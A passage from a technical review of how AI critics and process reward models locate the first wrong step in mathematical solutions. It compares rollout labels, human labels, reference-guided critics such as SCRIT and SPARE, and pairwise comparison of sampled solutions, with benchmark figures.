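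Models do recover like this. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning and let them continue. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 left the error uncorrected in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 percent of the grade-school cases. They openly corrected it in fewer than 6 percent. A rollout labeler would count all of these right answers as successes.

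Tests with inserted mistakes probably overstate the problem, because the models recovered much less often from their own. When a model's unaltered reasoning on the same kind of problem ended in a wrong conclusion, its final answer was right at most about one time in nine.

Small samples add more noise. Take a step from which one completion in ten would succeed. With eight completions, the chance of at least one success is

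1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57

The hard label is therefore "correct" 57 percent of the time and "wrong" 43 percent of the time, whether or not the step is right. A correct step in a very hard problem and a wrong step in an easy one can have the same success rate, so the label can't distinguish them.

Two papers deal with this sampling noise. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that the least reliable "correct" labels are those that rest on only one or two successes. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) proposes training on the count itself, K successes in N trials, instead of treating K/N as the true probability. Either approach gives a better estimate of a step's potential, but that estimate still doesn't establish whether the step is correct.

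#### How the labels compare

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares rollout labels with two alternatives by training 7-billion-parameter reward models on different labels and testing them on ProcessBench. The judge in the third row is Qwen2.5-72B, a general model prompted to check each step.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | GSM8K: errors located / correct passed | OlympiadBench: errors located / correct passed | Average F1 |
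|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 46.4% / 95.9% | 7.4% / 93.8% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (their own data) | 860,000 | 62.3% / 91.2% | 12.7% / 41.3% | 40.1 |
| Judge model (same solutions) | 860,000 | 44.0% / 99.0% | 24.7% / 97.1% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 53.1% / 95.3% | 35.7% / 87.3% | 56.5 |

Rollout labels did well on grade-school problems, where the paper's own rollout data gave the best F1 of the four datasets. They did badly on Olympiad problems. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's data approved nearly everything, while the model trained on the paper's data rejected most of the correct solutions and still located few errors. Human labels gave the best results with the fewest examples, even though they covered only competition problems from MATH.

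The ranking changed when the same reward models had to pick the best of eight solutions. The model trained on the larger rollout dataset came first and the one trained on human labels came third, although all four were within two points of each other and none beat a majority vote. This test checks only whether the chosen solution has the right final answer, so a model can score well by predicting which solutions will end correctly. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a verifier can find errors.

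Zhang and colleagues then kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40 percent of the 860,000. A reward model trained on these solutions did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, with less than half the data. The filter can't remove a label that both methods get wrong in the same way. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B was trained on labels filtered this way, and its score for finding the first error on Hard2Verify was less than half its ProcessBench average.

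#### Separating errors from repairs

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* offers a way to use final answers without treating a repaired error as a correct step. For each step, its model estimates two probabilities: αₜ, that the step breaks reasoning that was valid so far, and βₜ, that it repairs reasoning that was not. If pₜ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

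pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)βₜ

with p₀ = 1. In the egg problem, the false sum might have α = 0.9, so p falls to 0.1. If the next step recounts the eggs, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.8, p rises to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.81. The solution ends well, and the dip at the first step still marks the error.

Training combines human labels on individual steps with labels on whole solutions. Removing the possibility of repair lowered the ProcessBench average from 65.8 to 64.5, while removing the human step labels lowered it to 56.2. The whole-solution labels are therefore a useful supplement to the step labels, but they didn't replace them.

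### Reading the later steps

Most process reward models judge a step from the problem and the steps up to that point. GPRM, the verifier by Zhang and colleagues (the lead author is a different Zhang), also reads the rest of the solution and its own verdicts on the earlier steps. For each step it writes out four checks:

- whether the step is consistent with what came before;
- whether later steps make reasonable use of it;
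- whether its logic and calculations are valid;
- whether it still serves the original problem.

It then labels the step correct or incorrect and adds the label to its input for the next one.

When the verifier was not shown the later steps, it identified the correct step in 49.2 percent of cases, placed the error at a different step in 37.6 percent and missed the error in 13.2 percent. The share of misplaced errors fell to 15.7 percent when the later steps were included. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to exploratory steps, which look like mistakes until later reasoning uses and confirms them.

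Before its final round of training, the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 72.3 on ProcessBench with its full input. It averaged 61.1 without its earlier verdicts, 56.3 without the later steps, and 57.0 without either, so the earlier verdicts helped only when the verifier could also read the later steps. Reading ahead takes little extra computation when the solution is already complete. It added about 10 percent to the number of tokens the verifier processed and raised the time per problem from 12.5 to 17.8 seconds.

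The method also worked on agents. On Agent Error Bench, a set of failed runs by agents that use tools, the 14-billion-parameter version found the earliest critical error in 54 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for GPT-4.1 with a direct prompt.

Judging a step by what follows can lead a verifier to miss errors. Under the stricter conventions, a false claim is an error even if the solution later corrects it, but a verifier that has learned to accept detours may accept the false claim too. The training data could also teach the verifier to treat a wrong final answer as a sign of a wrong step. In the reinforcement learning stage, Zhang and colleagues had a model write continuations for steps known to be wrong, and kept only the continuations that ended in a wrong answer. This shortcut would help with most flawed solutions, but not with those that reach the right answer through a false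 step.

### Where an error shows and where it began

A verifier that reads forward may accept a wrong step because it looks plausible, and object only when the consequences become absurd. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. The question is what damages the insulin-producing cells of a 10-year-old boy with newly diagnosed diabetes. Step 2 of the candidate solution makes an unsupported causal claim. Steps 3 and 4 make reasonable statements about genetic risk and immune cells. Step 5 then mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", though furosemide is a diuretic drug that the body doesn't make. A forward-reading verifier incorrectly identified step 5, rather than step 2, as the first error.

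The PRO method works with an existing language model and needs no training. It checks each step in two directions. The incoming check tests whether the problem and the earlier steps support the step, and the outgoing check tests whether the step is a valid basis for the next one. If a step passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one, either that step or the next one could be wrong, so PRO splits both into smaller steps and checks again. The error appears at the first remaining failure.

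To find where the error began, the model proposes up to five candidate steps, including the one where the error shows. It rewrites each candidate and repeats the checks to see whether the inconsistency goes away. It then uses the results to rank the candidates and picks one. With Qwen2.5-32B as the underlying model, PRO located 68.1 percent of the errors in the grade-school part of ProcessBench with the ranking and 44.9 percent without it.

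On these short problems, PRO compares less favorably with GoV, a forward-reading method that also checks solutions in pieces. With Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods located the same share of errors. With Qwen2.5-72B, PRO located 76.8 percent of errors and GoV located 71.0 percent, but PRO passed 90.7 percent of the correct solutions while GoV passed 97.4 percent.

PRO does better relative to GoV when an error can affect more later steps. Wang and colleagues tested both methods with Llama-3.3-70B on number triangles, an arithmetic task whose depth they could vary. GoV scored 99.4 and PRO 98.4 at depth 2, but GoV scored 46.6 and PRO 56.5 at depth 8. On 450 medical solutions, half of them with an inserted error, PRO with Qwen2.5-32B located 40.0 percent of the errors, compared with 27.6 percent for GoV. However, it passed only 71.1 percent of the correct solutions, while GoV passed 81.8 percent.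 Part of PRO's gain in locating errors may therefore come from being stricter, which is also how a harsher prompt catches more errors while rejecting more correct solutions.

### Long reasoning

Checking every line of a long piece of reasoning is slow, and the critic can fail to track which results the answer depends on. *OPV* therefore first uses a summarizing model to reduce the reasoning to the steps that contribute to the final result, leaving out false starts and repeated calculations. The verifier then reads the summary, identifies the first wrong step, if there is one, and explains its finding.

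Shorter solutions are also easier for people to label. The OPV researchers collected more than 40,000 expert annotations, mainly for solutions on which repeated runs of the current verifier disagreed most. In reinforcement learning, the verifier received a reward of −1 if it was wrong about whether the solution contained an error. Otherwise, the reward was λ^d, where 0 < λ < 1 and d is the distance between the step it named and the labeled one. A near miss therefore earned partial credit, which ProcessBench doesn't give.

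On OPV-Bench, a held-out set of 2,200 expert-labeled solutions, the 32-billion-parameter verifier matched the experts' label exactly in 71.9 percent of cases, compared with 61.0 percent for the larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. The paper's headline F1 of 83.1 is for the easier task of detection. This F1 combines precision and recall on the correct solutions, so it isn't comparable with a ProcessBench score.

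The researchers used the verifier to check 674,000 mathematical solutions in a public training set that had been filtered only by final answer. It flagged 53,700 of them in at least six of eight runs. Experts reviewed 50 of the flagged solutions and confirmed an error or other defect in 44, which implies that about 7 percent of the whole set is faulty. Two of the six false alarms came from poor summaries with logical gaps that weren't in the original reasoning. A summary can also hide a mistake if the summarizing model fixes it or leaves it out. OPV also returns the index of a step in the summary, so someone who wants to correct the original reasoning still has to find the matching passage.

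### What the critic has to supply for itself

The critic that approved x + 44 could have found the mistake, but only by doing the sum itself and getting x + 59. On a harder problem, it may be unable to work out the correct result. Reading ahead helps only if later steps conflict with the error, and a candidate solution that uses the same false rule throughout may be consistent. PRO produces an alternative version of a suspect step, but the same model writes it after reading the candidate's earlier steps, so it can easily repeat the candidate's assumptions.

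Rollout labeling does use outside information, the known final answer, but only at the end of the solution. Giving the OPV verifier the correct final answer as well raised its exact matches on OPV-Bench from 71.9 to 78.9 percent, but slightly lowered them on the easier ProcessBench, from 80.9 to 80.1 percent. The untrained model that OPV started from fell much further on ProcessBench when given the answer, from 75.8 to 64.7 percent, perhaps because it compared answers instead of checking the argument. A final answer can show that a solution went wrong somewhere, but the critic needs another worked solution to see what, for example, the third step should have been.

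## Comparing a candidate with one correct reference

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) directly measured what a worked reference adds by running each of six language models as a critic on the same solutions with and without the reference. Every candidate solution contained an error, so the models only had to name the first wrong step. They were tested on 1,002 solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 solutions to competition problems from PRM800K.

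For five of the six models, a correct reference raised accuracy by 7 to 12 percentage points on the grade-school problems and by 4 to 15 points on the competition problems. GPT-4o, for example, went from 54.5 to 63.6 percent on the first set and from 39.3 to 43.7 percent on the second. Even with a reference, the best model misplaced more than a third of the grade-school errors and about half of the competition errors. The sixth model, Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which its developers had tuned for solving problems, fell from 45.0 to 30.4 percent on the grade-school set.

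A correct reference may help less when the model can already solve the problem. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 100 solutions, half of them wrong, and had people mark the first mistake in each wrong one. Three models then acted as critics, first with their own solution as the reference and then with a correct one. The strongest, an unnamed frontier model, had solved 93 percent of the problems. It placed 82 percent of the first mistakes within one sentence of the human label with its own solution, and 80 percent with the correct one. Gemma3-27B, which had solved 67 percent of the problems, improved from 39 to 52 percent. Qwen3-32B, which had solved about as many, fell from 68 to 57 percent, though with only 50 wrong solutions a gap of that size amounts to a handful of cases.

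### Training a critic with references

On a new problem, nobody has a correct reference yet. Tang and colleagues therefore use references only to produce training data, and the finished critic works without them. Their method, SCRIT (short for "self-evolving critic"), has a single model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write the critiques, check them and then learn from them. It works as follows:

1. Seven models each solve every problem once. A problem stays in the pool only if at least one solution reaches the known answer and at least one doesn't.
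2. The critic receives a candidate solution and a randomly chosen reference that reached the known answer.
3. The critic analyzes the reference first, writing down its key concepts, its crucial steps and the likely pitfalls.
4. With this analysis in view, the critic goes through the candidate step by step and stops at the first error.
5. It states whether the candidate is correct and, if not, which step is the first wrong one.
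6. It writes a corrected solution that follows the candidate's own approach up to the error and continues properly from there.
7. The same model, now without the reference, checks the corrected solution. If it finds any error, the critique is thrown out.
8. Tang and colleagues fine-tune the model on the surviving critiques. The training input contains the problem and the candidate but no reference, so the model has to learn to write the critique without one.

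A critique passed the check in step 7 for 51 percent of 665,000 problem-candidate pairs. The rate was 92 percent for grade-school problems and 27 percent for Olympiad problems, so the method yields the least training data where critics are weakest. Tang and colleagues used 170,000 of the passing critiques for training, half on correct candidates and half on incorrect ones.

Tang and colleagues got their reference answers by having another model solve the problems and keeping the answers that a reward model scored highly. People checked 100 of these answers and found about 85 percent correct, so some references were wrong and could mislead the critic.

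#### What the reference contributed

| Critiques used for training | Number | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0 | 37.8 |
| Written without a reference | 170,000 | 38.7 |
| Written with a reference, not validated | 10,000 | 37.2 |
| Written with a reference, validated | 10,000 | 40.2 |
| Written with a reference, validated | 170,000 | 45.1 |

The F1 in the table is an average over five problem sets, PRM800K and the four in ProcessBench. The scores use the protocol that also requires a valid correction, under which o1-mini scored 58.9. Tang and colleagues accept a step next to the labeled one, because people often disagree about which of two neighboring steps is wrong.

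In the comparison at 170,000 examples, both kinds of critique covered the same problems and candidates. Training on critiques written without a reference raised F1 by less than one point over the original model, while training on reference-guided critiques raised it by more than seven. The gain therefore came mostly from information in the correct solutions that the model couldn't supply itself, rather than from practice at writing critiques.

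In the main results, where the finished critic scored 45.0, the improvement was uneven. The critic's score rose from 68.9 to 80.2 on the grade-school problems, from 50.9 to 60.0 on MATH, and by 7 to 8 points on each of the two Olympiad sets, but only from 23.7 to 24.6 on PRM800K.

Tang and colleagues tried a third way of making training data, in which the model inserts a mistake into a correct solution and then criticizes the result. The labels should be clean because the critic knows where the error is, but the inserted mistakes were mostly simple, such as arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables. With more training data, the share of solutions the resulting critic could correct dropped to 49.0 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for the reference-guided critic.

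#### Critics that reject only the final answer

A critic with a reference can detect that a candidate's final answer is wrong without finding the step that made it wrong. If a candidate has 12 steps and its first error is in step 4, the critic might approve steps 1 to 11, find that the answer in step 12 differs from the reference's, and report step 12 as the first error, eight steps too late. Tang and colleagues found that their critic often did this, even though it had analyzed the reference first.

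The check in step 7 removes many of these cases. The corrected solution has to keep every step that the critic approved, so if the critic approved the mistake in step 4, it stays. The correction then either contains a false step or jumps to an answer that doesn't follow. In one example, the critic missed the first error in a trigonometry solution, its correction ended in a conflicting answer, and the check rejected the critique.

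Validation raised F1 by 3.0 points in the smaller test with 10,000 examples. Without it, the trained critic scored 37.2, slightly below the original model's 37.8, so training on unfiltered critiques did not help at this scale.

The check is better at catching critiques that place the error too late than those that place it too early. If the critic wrongly marks step 2 as the first error but writes a valid correction from there, the critique passes with the wrong label. The same can happen when the critic marks an error in a correct candidate. The checking model also has no reference, so it may accept a bad correction for the same reasons it accepts bad candidates.

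Some prompts can make the problem worse. *ExComm* gives its critic a full reference and requires it to report at least one uncorrected error whenever the agent's final answer is wrong. If the reference answer is right, such an error must exist, but a critic that can't find it still has to name something. The prompt in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) states that the final answer is wrong and supplies the correct one, but lets the critic reply that it can't identify an error.

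### Matching the steps of two solutions

SCRIT leaves it to the critic to decide how to use the reference. Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2025), in *SPARE*, ask for an explicit match between the steps. Their method labels every step of a candidate in one pass, and they use the labels to train a process reward model. The labeling model receives the problem, the reference and the candidate, with each sentence or step numbered, along with five worked examples. For each step of the candidate, it writes:

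- a short explanation of why the step is right or wrong;
- the numbers of the reference steps, problem sentences and other candidate steps that bear on it;
- the type of error, if there is one, such as a wrong calculation or a misunderstood concept;
- the label, correct or incorrect.

The simplest match is *one-to-one*. If the reference computes 3 × 4 = 12 and the candidate writes that 3 times 4 equals 12, the labeling model can judge the candidate's step using that reference step alone.

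The two solutions often divide the work differently, so the match has to be *one-to-many*. Suppose Jake has 10 candies, gives away 4 and buys 6. The reference first computes 10 − 4 = 6 and then 6 + 6 = 12. The candidate computes 10 + 6 − 4 = 12 in a single step. Neither reference step covers this calculation alone, so the labeling model has to combine them. Sometimes one reference step corresponds to several candidate steps instead. About 20 percent of the steps that Rizvi and colleagues labeled by hand needed more than one match.

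#### How accurate the labels are

Rizvi and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to label the steps in 30 solutions to grade-school problems and 56 to MATH problems, then compared its labels with human ones. The labels were 87.5 percent accurate on the first set and 76.2 percent accurate on the second. Rollout labeling scored almost the same, at 87.3 and 76.4 percent. An earlier method that matched each step to a single reference step, without writing an explanation, scored 75.6 percent on the grade-school problems.

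The two leading methods made different mistakes. When SPARE marked a step as wrong, it was right more than 80 percent of the time, but it missed more of the wrong steps. Rollouts caught more than 80 percent of the wrong steps but also flagged more correct ones. SPARE needed about 4,600 tokens per solution on MATH, compared with 10,600 for rollouts.

The reward models trained on these labels did much less well at finding first errors in ProcessBench. Each cell below gives results for MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, in that order.

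| Reward model | Errors located (%) | Correct solutions passed (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARE, Llama-3-8B | 6.1 / 3.3 / 2.8 | 91.6 / 87.6 / 82.2 | 11.4 / 6.4 / 5.4 |
| SPARE, Qwen2.5-3B | 16.0 / 11.1 / 14.0 | 89.2 / 85.0 / 83.8 | 27.1 / 19.6 / 23.9 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B (rollout labels) | 18.0 / 15.0 / 14.2 | 82.0 / 71.1 / 73.0 | 29.5 / 24.8 / 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (human labels) | 48.0 / 35.7 / 29.8 | 90.1 / 87.3 / 86.1 | 62.6 / 50.7 / 44.3 |

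Rizvi and colleagues emphasize that their models learned from only 40,500 solutions, about a tenth as many as Math-Shepherd, and accepted a high share of correct solutions. But both models accepted nearly every solution, including the incorrect ones. The better model's F1 on Omni-MATH was 23.9, barely above the roughly 22 that someone could get by guessing based on where errors usually occur. The model trained on human labels did far better, but it also started from a larger model specialized in mathematics, so the labels may explain only part of the difference.

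#### Where the matching fails

Rizvi and colleagues describe three kinds of failure. In the first, the labeling model ignores the reference. One problem asks for the 100th decimal digit of 6/7, which is 0.857142 repeating. The reference correctly gives the 100th digit as 1, the same as the fourth. The candidate gives the sixth digit as 0 and concludes that the 100th is also 0. The reference shows that the sixth digit is 2, but the labeling model confirmed that it was 0.

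In the second failure, the labeling model lost count of the steps. It stopped after the third step of a five-step solution and left the last two without labels.

In the third kind, two steps look alike but mean different things. For example, a problem asks how many ways four friends can divide the jobs for a dinner if two cook and the other two clean. The reference begins with four choices for the first cook and three for the second. The candidate begins with four choices for who cooks and three for who cleans, which is wrong because two people do each job. Both steps include "four" and "cooks", and the labeling model accepted the candidate's. Rizvi and colleagues attribute this to leniency, but the example also shows that similar wording can hide a difference in what is being counted.

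### When the candidate uses another method

The main objection to comparing steps is that a correct candidate may solve the problem differently from the reference. A flawed candidate may also use a different method, and then even a correct reference may give little help in finding the error.

One of the solutions that Han and colleagues collected counts the three-digit numbers with an odd number of even digits. It splits them into four cases: only the hundreds digit is even, only the tens digit is, only the units digit is, or all three are. For the first case it computes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, but the correct count is 4 × 5 × 5 = 100, because the hundreds digit can't be 0. The other three counts are also wrong, but the errors cancel, and the final total of 450 is correct.

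Suppose the reference splits the numbers into the same four cases. It has 100 where the candidate has 125, so the critic can go straight to the first error. Now suppose the reference instead pairs each even number with the next odd one, 100 with 101, 102 with 103, and so on. The two numbers in a pair differ only in whether the last digit is even, so exactly one of them has an odd number of even digits, and the answer is half of 900. This solution is also correct, but none of its intermediate results appears in the candidate, so the critic can compare only the final answers, which agree.

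For any step of the candidate, matching can have one of three outcomes:

- **The reference contains the same result.** This supports the step, but it doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it is sound, as the matching totals of 450 show.
- **The reference contains a conflicting result for the same quantity.** If the reference is right, the candidate went wrong at this step or earlier.
- **The reference contains nothing comparable.** The critic has to check the step on its own, as it would without a reference.

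Matching intermediate results can therefore narrow the search. If two solutions agree at step 4 and conflict at step 7, the first error is probably in step 5, 6 or 7. The more intermediate results the solutions have in common, the more matching can narrow the search.

A critic can also mistake a step that has no counterpart in the reference for one that conflicts with it. Rizvi and colleagues state that SPARE doesn't penalize valid alternative solutions, but under their prompt for MATH, the model should mark a step as incorrect if it "doesn't match or is factually incorrect". The prompt also lists "no step match" as a type of error. Read literally, these instructions would make the model mark a valid step as incorrect if it has no counterpart in the reference. But other parts of the prompt let the model judge a step from the problem itself, and the sample output accepts a step that has no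 match in the reference.

SPARE's labels had good precision, but Rizvi and colleagues generated the candidates with models they had fine-tuned on the datasets' own solutions. These candidates probably followed the same methods as the references more often than an unrelated model's solutions would, so we can't be sure the labels would be as precise when the methods differ.

#### Rewriting the reference to fit the candidate

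Srivatsa and colleagues tried to handle differences in method by changing the reference. In one of their examples, a problem about the kitchens on a space station, the reference calculates the answer directly in three steps, while the candidate takes six and introduces an unknown, x. The two share no intermediate value until the candidate's fourth step. Before looking for the error, the critic therefore rewrites the reference as a corrected version of the candidate, keeping the candidate's method and changing only what is needed to make it correct. It then compares the candidate with this version.

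| Model | Grade school: no reference / reference / rewritten | Competition: no reference / reference / rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 42.5 / 49.5 / 61.3 | 19.6 / 24.1 / 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 49.9 / 62.4 / 64.8 | 24.1 / 39.5 / 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 / 63.6 / 64.6 | 39.3 / 43.7 / 49.4 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 / 64.1 / 63.7 | 42.5 / 49.7 / 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 / 30.4 / 19.1 | 21.9 / 28.5 / 21.5 |

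The figures are the percentages of first errors each model located. Rewriting the reference helped Llama-3-70B most, raising its score on the grade-school problems by 12 points over its score with the original reference. LearnLM, which Google trained for tutoring, gained almost nothing, perhaps because it was already good at using a reference in a different form.

Qwen2.5-72B-Math did worst with the rewritten reference because it often rewrote the reference incorrectly. It left the candidate's error in place and added false steps so that the solution would end in the reference's answer. One rewrite gave several contradictory values for x, although the model could solve the same step correctly when it worked on the problem alone. In a check of 90 rewritten references, about 70 percent of this model's were correct, compared with more than 93 percent for most of the other models.

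Srivatsa and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which errors the models would locate. The most informative feature was how closely the reference resembled the candidate up to the first error. Whether the model could solve the problem itself was among the least informative. The link with resemblance is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the improvement from rewriting.

However, the model has to work out where the candidate went wrong before it can write a minimal correction, so part of the gain may come from a second attempt at the task. And if the candidate's whole approach can't work, no small change will repair it, so the rewritten version will have to depart from the candidate anyway.

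### Instructions that allow for other methods

Most prompts that include a reference also include a warning not to treat it as the only correct solution. *OPV* also tells the critic that the reference may have gaps or be only a hint, and suggests testing a doubtful step by looking for a counterexample. This helps because a counterexample depends only on the candidate's claim, not on the reference's method.

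Graders of full proofs need more detailed rules, because they have to decide whether an unfamiliar argument is complete. The prompt in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) includes a marking scheme along with the reference. It tells the grader to use the reference to judge whether a proof is sufficient, without requiring the proof to take the same approach. An issue counts only if it occurs in the approach the proof takes.

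*RefGrader* (2025) requires that an alternative step serve the same purpose in the argument as the step it replaces, that the reasoning after it remain valid, and that it not contradict key facts in the reference. An incomplete alternative gets no credit. The rule about contradictions is safe if the reference is correct, since two correct solutions to the same problem can't contradict each other. The grader still has to check that the two statements are about the same thing, because x may stand for different quantities in the two solutions.

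The prompt by Han and colleagues is more lenient toward the candidate. It tells the critic not to flag a different but valid approach, an equivalent expression, a failed attempt that the candidate later corrects, or a slip that doesn't affect later steps. If the final answer matches the reference, the critic should accept the solution unless a step contains an undeniable error. The critic should also accept any step it is unsure about.

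These rules suit the study's purpose of finding mistakes to use in training another model, but they make the critic less likely to catch false steps in solutions with right answers. Zheng and colleagues found such steps in half of the Olympiad solutions with right answers, so a critic that accepts a solution because its answer matches the reference would miss many errors on those problems. Still, Qwen3-32B, working under these rules, rejected the digit-counting solution even though its total of 450 was correct.

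*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* mostly avoids the problem by giving the critic only the correct final answer, so the critic has no other method to compare the candidate with. The prompt still needs an instruction not to flag longer routes or abandoned attempts.

### Recognizing a missing argument

A reference can also help when the candidate contains no false statements but leaves out something essential. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) describe a case from research mathematics in *ProofCouncil*. Their system has one model write a proof and another criticize it over many rounds. They entered it in FirstProof, a challenge with ten research problems whose solutions weren't public, and expert referees graded the results.

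On the eighth problem, the critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected. The proof depended on a technical claim, and the works it cited for that claim didn't prove it. Afterwards, Schmitt and colleagues gave the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro in three stages:

| What the model had seen | Its assessment |
|---|---|
| The proof alone | Partly identified the weak point, but asked only for minor revisions |
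| The human solution as well | Asked for major revisions and recognized that the missing part was substantial |
| The referees' reports as well | Agreed with high confidence that the central claim had no proof or support |

Without the reference, the model had already looked at roughly the right place, but it misjudged how much the gap mattered. A human solution shows how much work an expert needed to establish the claim, so a proof that replaces that work with a citation looks far less complete beside it. The critic has to compare the arguments for the claim and not just the results, because the candidate may state the same claim as the reference.

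The diagnostic tested one model on one proof, without a control. The model might have become harsher on any second reading, or it might have taken the presence of another solution as a hint that the first was wrong. The third problem in the challenge would make a useful comparison, because the critic rejected that proof in every round but the referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions. If seeing the human solution led the model to accept the proof, that would be better evidence that a reference improves the model's judgment rather than just making it stricter.

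## Comparing several sampled solutions in one reading

When no correct reference is available, a critic can compare the candidate with other sampled solutions, which can be useful even if they are wrong. If two solutions give different values for the same quantity, the critic can check the steps that produced those values.

### Using a disagreement to find the error

Take the question of how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3. The candidate solution has four steps:

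1. There are 100/2 = 50 multiples of 2.
2. 100/3 is about 33.3, so there are 33 multiples of 3.
3. Both counts include the multiples of 6. 100/6 is about 16.7, which rounds up to 17.
4. The answer is 50 + 33 − 17 = 66.

The critic also has three independently generated references:

- **Reference A** uses the same method but finds 16 multiples of 6, so its answer is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67.
- **Reference B** counts the numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 3. There are 33 of them, and 100 − 33 = 67.
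- **Reference C** counts in blocks of six. Each block contains four numbers divisible by 2 or 3, so the 16 blocks from 1 to 96 contain 64. Adding 98, 99 and 100 gives 67.

The candidate and reference A agree on 50 and 33, then differ at step 3. The critic now only has to check whether there are 16 or 17 multiples of 6 up to 100. Since 6 × 16 = 96 and 6 × 17 = 102, there are 16, and step 3 is the first erroneous step. The critic used the disagreement to find which step to check, but needed the multiplication to determine which solution was right.

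Comparing the candidate with reference A would have exposed the candidate's error even if reference A's answer had also been wrong. Suppose reference A had rounded 33.3 up to 34 and answered 50 + 34 − 16 = 68. It would then differ from the candidate at steps 2 and 3. The critic would check both steps and find that the candidate is right at step 2, because 3 × 34 is more than 100, and wrong at step 3.

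References B and C are harder for the critic to use. Their answer of 67 conflicts with the candidate's 66, so there must be an error somewhere, but neither reference has a step that corresponds to the candidate's step 3. The number 33 appears in both the candidate and reference B, but this match is misleading because 33 counts the multiples of 3 in the candidate and the numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 3 in reference B.

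Suppose that reference A also rounds up to 17, and that the critic doesn't have B or C. The two solutions agree at every step and both answer 66, so the comparison gives the critic no reason to question step 3. The critic will miss the error unless it checks the rounding independently. Adding more references that round up wouldn't change this, but adding B would, because B never counts the multiples of 6. A reference that uses the candidate's method can locate an error precisely but may well repeat it. One that uses a different method is less likely to repeat the error, but is harder to align with the candidate.

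Solutions can also share one error and differ on another. If the candidate and reference A both counted 51 even numbers and then disagreed about the multiples of 6, a critic that looked only at the disagreement would name step 3, although the first error would be in step 1.

### Judging solutions together or separately

*Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) argues that finding the wrong one of two conflicting solutions is easier than deciding whether a single solution is wrong. Huang's system uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to solve problems from the International Physics Olympiad. For each part of one problem, the model writes four solutions. It then reviews them in pairs, looking for errors, and writes a corrected solution for each pair. Finally, it combines the two corrected solutions in the same way.

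One part of the problem asks for a force that pushes a mass away from the center. In 5 of 20 solutions, the model added a minus sign, which made the force pull the mass back, like a spring. In the next part, the model added the same sign in 5 of 20 solutions when copying the correct result. Whenever it reviewed a solution with the right sign alongside one with the wrong sign, it wrote a new solution with the right sign.

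The review can't help in this way if both solutions have the wrong sign. If each solution independently had a one-in-four chance of the error, both would be wrong in 1 pair in 16, and all four solutions would be wrong 1 time in 256. With only two solutions per part, the system would get both parts right about 88 percent of the time, close to Huang's estimate that such a version would have about a 90 percent chance of a perfect score on this problem. However, the model came out after the competition, so it may have seen the problem in training, which would make the right sign easier to pick.

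Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, tested the same idea on more problems. A model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and graded them from 1 to 10, either one at a time or in pairs. With gpt-oss-20b, grading in pairs rather than one at a time raised the rate of right choices by 10 percentage points on a mathematics competition and 7 points on a set of programming problems. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, often gave most solutions high marks when it graded them one at a time. On one programming problem, it gave 12 of the 16 solutions full marks, although only 4 were correct.

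Older models often gained nothing from seeing two solutions together. Zhao and colleagues collected hard pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution. They first asked models to judge the solutions separately, then showed them both solutions, told them that at least one was correct, and suggested tracing the disagreement to its source.

| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions rejected | Right choice expected from separate verdicts | Right choice when comparing |
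|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 31.0% | 53.8% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 22.5% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 44.5% | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 56.5% | 66.0% | 80.0% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 68.8% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

The fourth column gives the score a model would get by choosing the solution it had accepted, or choosing at random if it had accepted or rejected both, which is the average of the previous two columns. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did clearly better than this score when it compared the solutions, and GPT-4o did worse than chance. These models are from 2024 and current ones are far stronger, but the results show that a disagreement helps only if the critic can work out which side is right.

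A critic can also narrow its search without any references. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) repeatedly splits a solution in half and asks a model to propose errors in each part while it can still see the whole solution. Three rounds of splitting produce up to 15 pieces, counting the whole solution and the intermediate parts. The model examines every part in turn, whereas a disagreement between solutions singles out a part that is more likely to contain an error.

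### Comparison as a tie-break

The pairs in the table came from experiments that Zhao and colleagues published in February 2025. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write many solutions to a problem and choose the best one:

1. The model writes 200 solutions.
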